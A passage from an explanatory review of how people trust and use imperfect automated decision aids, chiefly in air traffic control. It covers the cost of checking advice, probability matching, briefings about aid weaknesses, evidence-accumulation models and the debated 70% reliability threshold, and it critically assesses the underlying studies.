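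The rule leaves out one risk, which is that a check can persuade the user to reject right advice. Suppose a check catches 80% of errors but also leads the user to reject 5% of right answers. In 1,000 easy cases, the aid gives 50 wrong answers and 950 right ones. Checking them all corrects 40 errors but creates about 48 new ones. In 1,000 hard cases, it corrects 280 errors and creates about 33. If *f* is the chance of rejecting right advice and *M* is the cost of doing so, the full rule is to check when

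*eqL* > *C* + (1 − *e*)*fM*.

The choice between following the aid and deciding alone is a special case of this rule. A user who is right 75% of the time and ignores the aid's answer will correct 75% of its errors and reject 25% of its right answers. If judging takes the user no time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the user should ignore the aid under this rule whenever its reliability is below 75%, as before.

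Conflict alerts differ from reroutes because a missed conflict can lead to a collision. With *L* that large, almost any chance of error justifies a check, and the FAA requires controllers to evaluate every alert anyway. Situation-specific information can affect the order and depth of checks, but seldom whether to make one. A controller with several checks waiting can compare *eqL*/*C*, the expected loss avoided per second of checking. If two checks take equally long and the possible errors are equally serious, the controller should start with the advice more likely to be wrong, unless a conflict is so close that it must be handled first.

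### Probability matching

Real users can lose much of an aid's benefit even when they know its reliability. One way is to agree with an 80% reliable aid about 80% of the time, as though the right response were to reject one answer in five. If the user has no way to tell which answers are wrong, this gives

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The user accepts a right answer in 64% of cases and rejects a wrong one in another 4%, so they are right in 68% of cases. That is 12 percentage points lower than if they accepted every answer (80%) and 7 points lower than the example user would achieve alone (75%).

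Psychologists call this probability matching. They call the better policy, always choosing the likelier option, maximising. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the same calculation for a choice between two buttons that pay out 70% and 30% of the time. Maximising wins 70% of the time and matching 58%. Some people fall between the two, which is called over-matching. Researchers dispute how readily people resort to matching, as the paper's title indicates.

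For a yes-or-no aid with reliability *r* above 50%, matching (following the aid only as often as it is correct) lowers expected accuracy by (1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1) compared with always following it. The loss is greatest, at 12.5 percentage points, when the aid is 75% reliable. The loss can be larger for an aid that recommends one of several routes, because rejecting a bad route does not identify the best one.

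The standard example in air traffic research is Wiegmann's (2002) experiment with an aid that was right on 80% of trials. According to Zingale and Woroch (2019), in *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook*, one group of participants accepted an average of 95% of the aid's recommendations and a second group accepted 82%. The second group performed worse. If participants rejected recommendations at random, the expected scores would be 77% for the first group and about 69% for the second.

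Two FAA reports disagree about whether these participants knew the aid's reliability. Woroch and colleagues wrote in 2017 that some participants agreed with the aid at a rate close to its "purported reliability", which implies that they had a stated figure to match. The researchers took the result as a warning against giving users percentages, and described reliability in words in their own study. In 2019, Zingale and Woroch used the same experiment to argue for giving users reliability information. They wrote that the participants did not know the aid's reliability and were trying to match the rate they had experienced.

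Whether participants knew the figure affects what designers can learn from the experiment. If they did, knowing it did not stop them from matching, and if they did not, the experiment cannot show whether giving people a figure helps or harms. Either way, accepting every recommendation was the better strategy if participants had no other evidence, and Bartlett and McCarley cite the experiment as one in which participants had no access to the raw data.

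In three experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, 113 people judged whether speckled images were mostly orange or mostly blue. They could see the images themselves and were told that the aid was right 93% of the time. Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. They would have done better still by ideally weighting both its judgements and their own.

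Of the seven models the researchers tested, a form of probability matching came closest to the participants' sensitivity. In this model, the user defers to the aid at random on 93% of trials and uses their own judgement on the rest. With an aid that is 80% reliable and a user who is right 75% of the time, this strategy would give 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for rejecting answers blindly.

The scores alone do not prove that participants were matching. Participants leaned towards the aid's answers much less than the matching model predicts, and none of the models fitted both their sensitivity and their bias. Bartlett, Duncan-Reid and McCarley (2023) describe another explanation from earlier research, a "sluggish" version of the contingent criterion model, in which people shift their evidence threshold in the right direction after seeing the aid's answer, but not far enough.

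Both explanations affect the prediction about overall reliability. If the only choice is to follow the aid or work alone, an ideal user gains nothing from learning that a 90% reliable aid is right in 98% of easy cases and 82% of hard ones. But a user who blindly follows the aid at a rate equal to its reliability would improve from 82% to 83.3% correct by using the separate figure for each situation. With the aid that is right in 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones, the same user would improve from 68% to 72.5%, which is still worse than working alone.

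People who give a good aid too little weight might gain more from learning where it is almost always right, if this persuades them to accept its answers there. They have more room to improve when the aid is very reliable, since *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* and *Leaving money on the table* (2025) both found that users fell further short of the ideal as reliability rose. So an experiment could find a benefit at high overall reliability, where the simple calculation predicts none, because users were not making the best choice before they had this information.

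## Experiments that told users in advance when the aid would be weak

The simplest way to give controllers situation-specific information is a briefing. An instructor describes the traffic situations in which an aid performs poorly, and the controllers must remember them and recognise them when they occur. Researchers have tested such briefings on air traffic controllers and on novices, with different results.

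### A warning about free flight

Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, had controllers look for conflicts in a real-time simulation with an automated aid. The aid was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in free flight, where some aircraft left their flight plans. Before the experiment, Masalonis gave one group a small amount of training, warning them that the aid would do worse in free flight, but did not warn the other group.

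The warned controllers trusted the aid less in free flight, as Masalonis had predicted, but their overall performance was no better. They reported more conflicts, both real and mistaken, a shift in bias. They also said they were more likely in general to accept the aid's judgements without question. Masalonis considered this mostly appropriate.

The warning lowered trust in the aid during free flight but made people more willing to accept its judgements in general. These findings are compatible, since a warning that confines the problem to free flight also implies that the aid is dependable elsewhere. Suppose, for example, that unwarned controllers notice that the aid sometimes fails, cannot tell when, and accept 70% of its answers in all traffic. Warned controllers might accept 90% in normal traffic and 60% in free flight. If the two kinds of traffic are equally common, the warned group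 accepts 75% overall, compared with 70% for the unwarned group.

Performance can stay about the same despite the shift in bias because a slight lean towards one answer has little effect on accuracy. Ana, the invented controller from earlier, caught 84 of 100 conflicts and raised 16 false alarms in 100 safe cases. If her sensitivity stays the same but she becomes a little readier to report a conflict, she might catch 88 and raise 21 false alarms. Her accuracy drops only from 84% to 83.5%, and she may still be doing a better job, since a missed conflict is far more serious than a false alarm.

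Either more or less reliance on the aid could have produced this shift, because both can raise hits and false alarms together. If the aid tended to give too many alerts, controllers who accepted more of its answers would also have reported more conflicts, real and mistaken. Controllers who doubted the aid in free flight may instead have reported conflicts there that it had not flagged.

The lack of improvement in performance also fits the calculation for an ideal user, who benefits from knowing that an aid is weak only if they can do better without it. In free flight, a controller may be no better than the aid at predicting what a pilot will do next.

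Among the unwarned controllers, those who trusted the aid more also said they accepted its judgements more readily. Masalonis found no such relationship in the warned group. Perhaps the unwarned controllers went by their general feeling about the aid, while the warned controllers had a rule to follow. But the two groups may not really differ. The acceptance scale was also new and experimental, and it relied on controllers' descriptions of their own behaviour, which may not match what they did.

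### Expecting a failure

The controllers in this experiment both heard about the aid's weakness and saw it for themselves. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of instructions from that of experience. Participants handled simulated air traffic with automation that detected and resolved conflicts. It failed only once, by missing a conflict, so any differences in how reliable participants expected it to be came from the instructions. Some participants read that reliability would stay constant and others that it would vary, and the failure came when they expected either high or low reliability.

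Participants trusted the automation more when they expected high reliability, although it was working equally well. They were better at noticing the failure when they expected low reliability. Instructions alone can therefore direct users' attention to the right period, even if they have never seen the aid fail. This matters for conflict aids that rarely fail, because their users get few chances to learn from experience.

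The benefit may still have come from a change in response bias. The only error to catch was a missed conflict, so participants who became more willing to suspect a conflict would catch it more often even if their sensitivity had not changed. Bowden and colleagues also found that trust rose with time on the task before the failure. A warning at the start of a shift may therefore lose influence as the aid continues to give correct answers.

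Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, measured both sensitivity and bias in a task outside air traffic control. Seventy adults, most of them students, looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An aid drew a box around anything it classed as a mine. Its accuracy stayed at 83%, but the researchers varied the mix of errors between two settings. They told half the participants about the false alarm rate before each block of 100 images.

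| Setting | Mines found, of 50 | False alarms, of 50 empty images | Share of alerts that are true | Share of "no mine" answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 39 | 6 | 87% | 80% |
| Many false alarms | 45 | 12 | 79% | 88% |

In the second setting, an ideal user would give less weight to an alert and more weight to the absence of one. Uninformed participants instead became more willing to report a mine when the aid reported one. Informed participants kept almost the same bias in both settings and trusted the aid more than uninformed participants did in both. But their sensitivity was no better than the uninformed group's. Average accuracy across all participants was 81% to 82% with the aid and 84% in a practised block without it.

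Participants who were warned about false alarms trusted the aid more than those who were told nothing, even though the instructions overstated how often it would raise them. Knocton and colleagues told participants that the aid would raise a false alarm on 24% or 12% of "the trials". These were shares of the empty images only, so the true shares of all trials were 12% and 6%. People who took the instructions literally expected twice as many false alarms as they got.

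### Choosing routes around a storm

In the rerouting experiment by Woroch and colleagues, trained participants scored higher than untrained ones under high workload, whereas briefings did not make Masalonis's controllers or the sonar participants more accurate. The rerouting experiment tested 16 volunteers aged 25 to 52 from the FAA's technical centre in Atlantic City, none of whom had used traffic management tools. Eight received training on when the aid would be reliable, and the other eight did not.

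In each scenario, participants had to find the best of the six open routes for each of five flights, using this score:

score = 8.1(70 − *W*) + 14(20 − *O*) + 9(20 − *N*) + 7.4(20 − *D*),

where *W* is the severity of the weather, *O* and *N* are the numbers of aircraft forecast along the route in the participant's own centre and in the neighbouring one, and *D* is the delay in minutes.

| Factor | Range on open routes | Points lost per unit | Largest possible effect |
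|---|---|---|---|
| Weather severity | 1 to 50 | 8.1 | 397 |
| Aircraft in own centre | 1 to 15 | 14 | 196 |
| Aircraft in neighbouring centre | 1 to 15 | 9 | 126 |
| Delay, in minutes | −10 to 20 | 7.4 | 222 |

The best route was sometimes hard to identify. Suppose two routes both have 8 aircraft in the neighbouring centre and a 6-minute delay. The first has a weather value of 20 and 5 aircraft in the participant's own centre, and scores 827. The second has milder weather, at 12, but 11 aircraft in the participant's own centre, and scores 807. Participants knew how the score worked, but they had only 48 seconds per flight, so they probably relied more on estimates than on calculation.

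For each flight, the aid marked one or three recommended routes with an asterisk and showed their details immediately. Participants had to wait three seconds to see the details of any other route, so inspecting every route in a scenario involved 75 seconds of waiting with one recommendation per flight and 45 seconds with three. They lost 500 points for exceeding the four-minute limit, plus 10 more for every further 10 seconds.

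Participants divided their time between the main task and two side tasks. In one, they watched a grid of airspace sectors and typed in the details whenever a cell turned red. In the other, they read incoming messages, forwarded those that mentioned the airports in the scenario and acknowledged the rest. Together, the side tasks required a response every 30 seconds on average under low workload and every 12 seconds under high workload.

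In the reliable scenarios with one recommendation, the aid picked the best route for four flights out of five and the second best for the other. In the unreliable ones, it always picked the second or third best of the six. If only the best route counts as right, the aid was therefore 80% reliable in the reliable scenarios and 0% in the unreliable ones, though even its bad advice was better than a random choice.

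### Teaching the pattern

All 16 participants learned that the aid's reliability would vary from one scenario to the next. The trained group also saw three slides explaining how. The aid used one of two algorithms, X or Y, and each was reliable for traffic in only one direction.

| | Eastbound, San Francisco to Denver | Westbound, New York to Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm X | Reliable | Unreliable |
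| Algorithm Y | Unreliable | Reliable |

The slides explained this pattern by saying that the developers of X had supposedly consulted United Airlines and the centres handling its eastbound flights, while those of Y had consulted JetBlue and the centres handling its westbound flights. Trained participants kept a printed copy of the pattern, and the software displayed the algorithm and direction before each scenario, so they could tell in advance whether to expect good advice, though they had no reliability percentages.

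The untrained group saw the same labels but had little chance of working out what they meant. Each algorithm was reliable half the time, and the aid was also reliable half the time in each direction, so users could predict its reliability only by considering algorithm and direction together. To hide this pattern further, the researchers told the group that the practice scenarios used "Algorithm P", a blend of the other two.

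After each scenario, the software gave untrained participants feedback by showing them the score of every route, which routes the aid had recommended and which they had chosen. Other research suggests that people can learn a simpler pattern this way. In experiments on imperfect alarms, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) found that participants adjusted to an aid's accuracy from feedback after each trial, and that those who also had information about its accuracy adjusted only slightly faster. Training may therefore have a larger advantage over experience when the pattern is a hidden combination of two labels than when users can easily see it.

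Real controllers, on the other hand, rarely get feedback this clear, because acting on an alert hides whether it was right.

### Training helped when people were busy

In the two scenarios without recommendations, the trained and untrained groups scored almost the same (*p* = 0.942). The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not truly differ. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05. The next table shows the results for the eight scenarios with recommendations.

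| Comparison | Higher rerouting score | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high workload | Low workload | < 0.001 |
| Reliable or unreliable recommendations | Reliable | < 0.001 |
| Trained or untrained, all scenarios | No significant difference | 0.089 |
| Trained or untrained, low workload | No significant difference | 0.703 |
| Trained or untrained, high workload | Trained | 0.010 |
| One or three recommendations, all scenarios | No significant difference | 0.796 |
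| One or three, when reliable | One | 0.039 |
| One or three, when unreliable | No significant difference | 0.264 |

A separate test confirmed that the effect of training depended on workload (*p* = 0.003). Woroch and colleagues attribute this to the time available. Participants with few side tasks could look at the alternatives themselves, so knowing when to trust the aid mattered less. When there were many side tasks, the trained group could accept good advice quickly and save its checks for the scenarios with bad advice. The calculation of when a check is worth the time predicts the same pattern, and also that the benefit should disappear when users are too busy to check anything, but an experiment with two levels of workload cannot test that second prediction.

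The trained group did not get its higher scores by neglecting the side tasks. Accuracy on both was above 90%, and the groups' response times did not differ overall on either task. Responses to both were slower under high workload.

Woroch and colleagues reported no significant sign that the effect of training on scores depended on the aid's reliability, although training might be expected to help most when the aid was weak. This does not contradict their explanation, because training could help in both kinds of scenario, by saving time when the aid was reliable and prompting a search for better routes when it was weak. Accepting bad advice also did limited harm, as the aid's worst recommendation was the third-best route. With eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

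Participants scored lowest when they were busy and the aid was unreliable. Unreliable advice did less harm when they had time to look further.

The results on the number of recommendations are less clear than the researchers' conclusions suggest. A participant who always picked the best of three recommendations would have ended up with routes of the same rank as someone who accepted a single recommendation. When the aid was reliable, participants scored better with one recommendation, perhaps because they did not have to compare three. When it was unreliable, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.264). This result does not support the claim in Woroch and colleagues' discussion that three recommendations were better in that case, or their suggestion that a less reliable tool may do better to offer several.

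### What participants said about the aid

After each flight, participants rated how much they had relied on the aid's recommendation, from 1 to 10. The average rose from 4.11 when the aid was unreliable to 6.48 when it was reliable. The untrained group's ratings were about the same in both conditions, so nearly all of this rise came from the trained group, whose ratings must have risen by four to five points.

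Ratings of the aid's performance after each scenario showed a similar difference. The trained group rated the aid 4.03 in unreliable scenarios and 7.19 in reliable ones, while the untrained group rated it 4.75 and 5.46. In Lee and See's terms, the trained group showed better resolution, at least in its ratings.

Participants gave these ratings before they saw the routes' scores, so a trained participant who knew that Algorithm X was handling westbound traffic could have rated the aid lower because of the training alone, without noticing anything about its advice. The ratings show that participants had absorbed the training, but they are weaker evidence that it changed what participants did. The number of routes participants inspected and how often they chose a recommended one would have been more direct evidence, but Woroch and colleagues reported neither.

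The average reliance ratings reported for low and high workload probably contain a misprint. The researchers concluded that people relied on the aid more under high workload (*p* = 0.036), but the averages they give are 5.14 for low workload and 5.16 for high, a trivial difference on a ten-point scale. These averages are also inconsistent with the averages by reliability. Both pairs cover the same scenarios, so they should have the same midpoint, but the midpoint is 5.15 for workload and 5.30 for reliability. The midpoints would agree if the high-workload average were 5.46. Even then, workload would have changed reported reliance by only a third of a point, compared with 2.4 points for reliability.

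Participants remembered a much larger effect. At the end of the experiment, they rated their likelihood of using a suggested route at 6.63 when busy and 4.75 when not. Their ratings after each flight provide little support for this difference, which is another reason to be careful with people's own accounts of how they use an aid.

The final questionnaire also compared the groups' general opinions.

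| Rating at the end, from 1 to 10 | Trained | Untrained | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's performance | 7.13 | 5.00 | 0.010 |
| Likelihood of using a suggested route | 6.56 | 4.81 | 0.043 |
| Trust in the aid | 6.25 | 4.88 | 0.092 |
| Own performance without relying on the aid | 6.75 | 6.00 | 0.375 |
| Performance of person and aid together | 7.25 | 6.63 | 0.457 |
| Overall workload | 6.25 | 7.13 | 0.413 |

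Both groups used the same aid and saw the same number of bad recommendations, but the group that knew about its weakness rated it more favorably. The difference in trust was not significant. Still, the ratings are consistent with the other two experiments, in which Masalonis's warned controllers showed greater acceptance and the informed sonar participants showed greater trust. There was no sign in any of the three experiments that telling people about an aid's weaknesses lowers their overall opinion of it.

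The reliability pattern may not fully explain the higher ratings. The slides also said that developers had consulted airlines and air traffic centres, which might make any tool sound more credible. An experiment could separate the two effects by telling a third group about the consultations but not the pattern.

Higher workload made the scenarios feel harder in every way the researchers asked about. Ratings of time pressure rose from 4.59 to 6.52, mental demand from 5.13 to 6.50 and frustration from 3.19 to 4.63. Confidence that the chosen route was a good one fell from 7.00 to 6.50. Time pressure, mental demand and effort rose more steeply when the aid gave one recommendation than when it gave three. This is a little surprising, since a single recommendation leaves less to compare. Three recommendations may have helped people who did not want to accept the first suggestion, because they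 could see other routes without waiting.

### Sixteen novices and many tests

Woroch and colleagues conclude that training on an aid's strengths and weaknesses "has a big impact on performance when workload is high". The test result implies that the groups differed by about 1.5 standard deviations under high workload, which is large, but with eight people in each group, the plausible range is about 0.4 to 2.6. The difference looks smaller in points. It was under 300 in a scenario where average scores were above 4,000. That is less than 60 points per flight, about the same as four fewer aircraft in the participant's own centre.

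The number of tests is another reason for caution. The researchers ran the same analysis on 13 measures, from rerouting scores to frustration. Each analysis tested 15 effects, for a total of 195, of which 104 involved training. If training had made no difference, about five of those 104 would still be expected to be significant by chance, and seven were. Four of the seven had *p*-values between 0.028 and 0.043, and two of these were three-way effects that the researchers could not interpret.

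The central finding has stronger statistical support than most of the others. The *p*-value of 0.003 for training and workload would narrowly remain significant after a strict correction for the 15 tests on the rerouting score, which requires a value below 0.0033. The training group's reported reliance also followed the aid's reliability (*p* < 0.001). Trained participants rated the physical demand of the task at 2.77, compared with 5.61 for the untrained group (*p* = 0.005), which is harder to explain. They may have clicked on fewer routes, but both groups did the same typing for the side tasks, so the gap may reflect differences in how people use a rating scale. If so, chance differences between the two groups of eight could have affected other measures too.

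Some features of the design may have favoured the training. Six of the 16 participants, three in each group, worked in the FAA's human factors laboratory and might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Every participant started with a reliable scenario, because the researchers did not want to put them off the aid. Participants also could not switch the aid off. Controllers who first use a new tool when it is performing badly can decide to ignore it, as one of Hunt's controllers did, and a briefing would then have to persuade them to use it again.

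Experienced staff might not respond as the novices in the experiment did. Woroch and colleagues expect traffic managers to fall back on solutions that have worked for them before if the aid disagrees with them or takes too many steps to use. They suggest that training for these managers focus on where the aid can add something, such as in situations they rarely meet or on problems it can solve faster. Newer staff have fewer solutions of their own and may respond more like the novices.

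Experience could also make the information more valuable. An expert who learns that a recommendation is probably bad may already have a better route in mind, while a novice has to search through the others. The controllers Masalonis warned may not have had this advantage in free flight. A test of the 2017 result would need experienced traffic managers, a tool whose weaknesses they can compensate for, and too much work for them to check everything.

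## How overall reliability changes trust and use

The trained and untrained groups in the rerouting experiment used the same aid, so training might help more or less with an aid of different overall reliability. The calculations for an ideal user predict that training helps most when the aid is about as accurate as the user. Knowing how people respond to overall reliability helps in judging that prediction. People can learn how reliable an aid is by seeing how often it is right or by being told what to expect, and what they see can differ from what they are told.

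### Controllers using imperfect aids

Professional controllers benefit from a reliable aid, but an inaccurate one can make them worse at noticing a conflict. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers with a conflict detection aid in simulated free flight. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected one particular conflict better when they worked manually than when they used the aid. Over a whole shift, though, the benefit of the conflicts an aid detects correctly might outweigh the harm done when it fails.

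Imperfect advice on how to resolve conflicts did less harm. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2016), 24 participants handled simulated traffic, half at medium density and half at high density. Each participant worked without an aid, with a reliable aid, and with two unreliable versions that differed in how much time remained before a secondary conflict. The aid improved performance and reduced workload, even when it was unreliable. Participants trusted the unreliable versions less, but they depended on them as much as on the reliable one and performed no worse.

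With 12 people at each traffic density, the experiment could have missed a modest drop in dependence. Still, it clearly shows that trust can change without a matching change in reliance. A faulty manoeuvre may also be easier to catch than a missing alert, since a controller can check a suggested turn before passing it to the pilot, while a missed conflict leaves nothing on the display to check.

The same team then tested professionals alongside novices in *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* (2017), adding a vertical situation display as a form of transparency. Both the display and the conflict resolution advisor helped professionals and novices at every traffic load, even when the advisor was imperfect.

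That study drew on an idea that *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) sums up as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". Automation helps people while it works, but the more it does for them, the worse they cope when it fails.

### What advice does to a decision

Explaining why better aids cause more harm when they fail requires describing how advice affects a decision. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) proposes a mathematical model of this process. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) explains the model step by step.

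The model treats a decision as a race. One running total of evidence builds up for "conflict" and another for "no conflict", and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer. Each total starts from a random low level and grows at a steady rate, which varies from one decision to the next. The response time is

(threshold − starting level) / rate + *t*₀,

where *t*₀ is the time it takes to see the display and press the key. The total that fits the aircraft usually grows faster, so most answers are right, but random variation sometimes lets the other one win.

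Advice can change this race by speeding up the total that agrees with the aid (excitation) and by slowing down the total that disagrees (inhibition). A total that grows at rate *v* without an aid grows at *v* + *E* when the aid supports it and at *v* − *I* when the aid opposes it.

Suppose two aircraft are in conflict and each total needs 2 more units. Without an aid, the total for "conflict" grows by 2.0 units a second and the total for "no conflict" by 1.5. The table shows what happens if advice produces only excitation or only inhibition, with a strength of 0.4. It leaves out *t*₀ and random variation.

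| | "Conflict" reaches threshold | "No conflict" reaches threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1.00 s | 1.33 s |
| Right advice, excitation | 0.83 s | 1.33 s |
| Right advice, inhibition | 1.00 s | 1.82 s |
| Wrong advice, excitation | 1.00 s | 1.05 s |
| Wrong advice, inhibition | 1.25 s | 1.33 s |

Without random variation, the "conflict" response wins every time, although right advice widens its lead and wrong advice nearly removes it. With random variation added, right advice would prevent errors and wrong advice would cause them, whether the aid works through excitation or inhibition. Accuracy alone therefore cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, but response times can, because excitation makes people faster when they agree with the aid and inhibition makes them slower when they disagree.

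Whether advice works by inhibition or excitation matters for misuse. Under inhibition, a person still needs enough evidence from the aircraft themselves before answering, so the aid's role is advisory, whereas under excitation the advice itself counts as evidence. If the strength of the advice rose to 0.6, wrong advice would produce a wrong answer under either mechanism, after 1.33 seconds with inhibition and 0.95 seconds with excitation. The wrong answer under excitation would come sooner than the right answer without an aid.

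In *Automated decision aids* (2023), Strickland's group applied the model to aids that were 75% and 95% reliable. Participants judged whether pairs of aircraft would conflict, with and without advice. Compared with working unaided, they were more accurate when the advice was right and made more errors when it was wrong. Both effects were larger with the 95% aid, which participants also trusted more. When they answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matched pairs judged without an aid, as inhibition predicts.

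Judging by the fitted model, participants treated the 75% aid mainly as an advisor but counted the 95% aid's advice directly as evidence. Participants who relied more on advice as direct evidence also trusted the aid more, although a correlation cannot show which came first. Strickland and colleagues report that, across their experiments, people mostly use inhibition when the aid is no better than they are and begin to use excitation when it is more accurate.

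A more reliable aid can mislead people less often overall, even if each of its errors is more likely to mislead them. In an invented example, wrong advice misleads people 40% of the time when it comes from a 95% reliable aid and 28% of the time when it comes from a 75% reliable one. In 1,000 cases, the 95% reliable aid gives 50 wrong answers and misleads people 20 times, while the 75% reliable aid gives 250 wrong answers and misleads them 70 times.

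### What people expect

In these experiments, participants could see for themselves how well the aid performed. In the experiment with a single automation failure, instructions alone changed participants' trust.

People can underestimate an aid's reliability even when they are told the correct figure. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in a simulated warehouse. Participants were told that the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, but it was right 75% of the time for everyone. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% gave more accurate estimates. One explanation is that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so they give too much weight to each error they see.

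In the sonar experiment by Knocton and colleagues, only the mix of the aid's errors changed, and participants trusted the aid about as much when it gave many false alarms as when it gave few. This suggests that trust depends more on how often an aid is right than on which kind of error it makes. Participants were less confident in their own ability when using the aid set to many false alarms than after practicing without the aid, and knowing the false alarm rate did not significantly improve their confidence.

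Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, varied both how reliable people expected an aid to be and how reliable it was in use, changing the two together. Their 193 participants, students and members of the public, chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 120 missions, and the aid recommended one of them. For about half the participants, both the recommendation and the calculations behind it were right in 65% of missions. For the rest, both were right in 90%. The instructions gave no figures but described the less reliable aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the other as "highly reliable" but imperfect. After each mission, participants found out whether the aid had been right.

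The researchers also varied transparency. All participants saw the aid's final scores for both vehicles, but half also saw how it had adjusted those scores for hazards such as thunderstorms. Seeing the adjustments made it easier to spot one that was missing or wrong.

Participants trusted the 90% reliable aid more than the 65% reliable one, with average ratings of 3.14 and 2.30 out of 5, and made correct decisions about three seconds faster with it. Situation-specific reliability information did not change trust, but it did change how well participants used correct recommendations. They did worse with the 65% aid than with the 90% aid without this information, but the gap was no longer significant when it was provided.

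Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented the disuse that low reliability causes, but their measure covers more than disuse. To score a hit, a participant had to accept a correct recommendation and correctly judge whether the information behind it was accurate. A participant who accepted the correct vehicle but missed a miscalculation did not score a hit, even though they had not rejected any advice.

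Transparency did not prevent misuse. Among participants who saw the extra detail, those with the 65%-reliable aid rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, while those with the 90%-reliable aid rejected only 65%. The reported *p*-value for this difference, 0.02, is one-sided; the two-sided value is about 0.04. The more reliable aid recommended the wrong vehicle in at most 12 missions, so a single mistake changed a participant's rate by at least eight percentage points. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the details when they believed the aid was reliable, but the study did not track where participants looked.

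### When reliability rises or falls

An aid's reliability can change after people start using it, for example when engineers improve the software or traffic patterns shift. How trust responds depends partly on how reliable the aid was at first. In an online experiment, 98 people judged whether images were mostly orange or mostly blue, with an aid whose reliability changed by 10 percentage points after every 50 images. Trust declined after a delay in the group whose aid fell from 100% to 50% reliability. It also declined in the group whose aid rose from 50% to 100%, even as those participants' accuracy improved.

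Another group started with a 70% reliable aid that improved to 100%. Their trust rose over the first four blocks of images and then levelled off. A poor start may therefore reduce trust lastingly, though improvement was hard to notice in this task because the colours were split 51 to 49, each image appeared for just over a second, and participants got no feedback on their answers. The group that started with a 50% reliable aid must still have followed it at times, because the group's accuracy rose with the aid's reliability.

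Expectations also affect how strongly people react to a change in an aid's reliability. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated X-ray task by Pop and colleagues, in which the aid began at 60%, 80% or 100% reliability and ended at 80%. People revised their estimates as the aid changed, and those who expected high reliability were more sensitive to the change. A controller told that a new conflict probe is excellent may react more sharply to its first few errors than one told that it is fairly good.

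Better calibrated trust does not always lead to better performance. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Merritt and colleagues, who found no evidence that people who adjusted their trust to a changing aid performed better or noticed more of its failures. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) unexpectedly found that people were more likely to resolve conflicts the automation had missed when they trusted it more than they usually did, by a factor of 1.36 for each point of trust. People who trusted the automation more than others did were neither better nor worse at resolving these conflicts.

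That link may arise because people both trust the automation more and catch more of its failures when they are coping well, rather than because trust makes them vigilant. The study's workload and fatigue results fit this explanation. People were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the automation missed for each point their workload rose above its usual level, and 1.40 times less likely for each point of extra fatigue.

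### The 70% threshold

Researchers often quote 70% as the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good. The figure comes from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon, which Rein and colleagues later repeated with different methods.

Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of performance with and without an imperfect aid. They scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few comparisons from studies with several levels of reliability got 2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

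Scores like these can mislead, because a large effect in a small study may miss significance and count as zero. Rein and colleagues used effect sizes instead. They measured each difference in standard deviations, a quantity called Cohen's *d*, which is separate from the *d*′ of signal detection theory. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they obtained

*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which is zero at 65%. The 95% confidence interval was 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only 24% of the variation between comparisons. Even that interval is probably too narrow, since the calculation treated several comparisons from the same study as if they were independent.

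Aids of similar reliability had very different effects in these studies. The next table shows the comparisons for aids that were 60% to 67% reliable, and one at 75% for contrast. Positive effects mean that people performed better with the aid.

| Task and users | Reliability | Main kind of error | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight, students | 60% | False alarms | −2.37 and −2.23 |
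| Simulated flight, students | 60% | Misses | −1.01 and 0.37 |
| Unmanned aircraft, pilots and students | 64% | False alarms or misses | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| Artificial visual search | 67% | Not reported | 2.89 and 3.23 |
| Air traffic control, certified controllers | 67% | Misses | 0.07 |
| Air traffic control, certified controllers | 75% | False alarms | 0.49 |

The threshold thus averages over tasks, users and kinds of error that differ more from one another than a 60% reliable aid differs from an 80% reliable one. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm. Both came from the same research group and measured performance on a secondary task. Without them, the line would have no crossing point.

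With certified controllers, the 67% reliable aid had almost no effect and the 75% reliable aid had a moderate benefit. This difference is consistent with a threshold near 70%, but it could just as easily come from the kind of error, because the first aid's errors were all missed conflicts and the second's were all false alarms.

A single threshold also doesn't account for how well people perform without an aid. Rein and colleagues point out that controllers already perform so well that even an 80% or 90% reliable aid might hinder them. Most participants in the 12 studies were not experts in their task.

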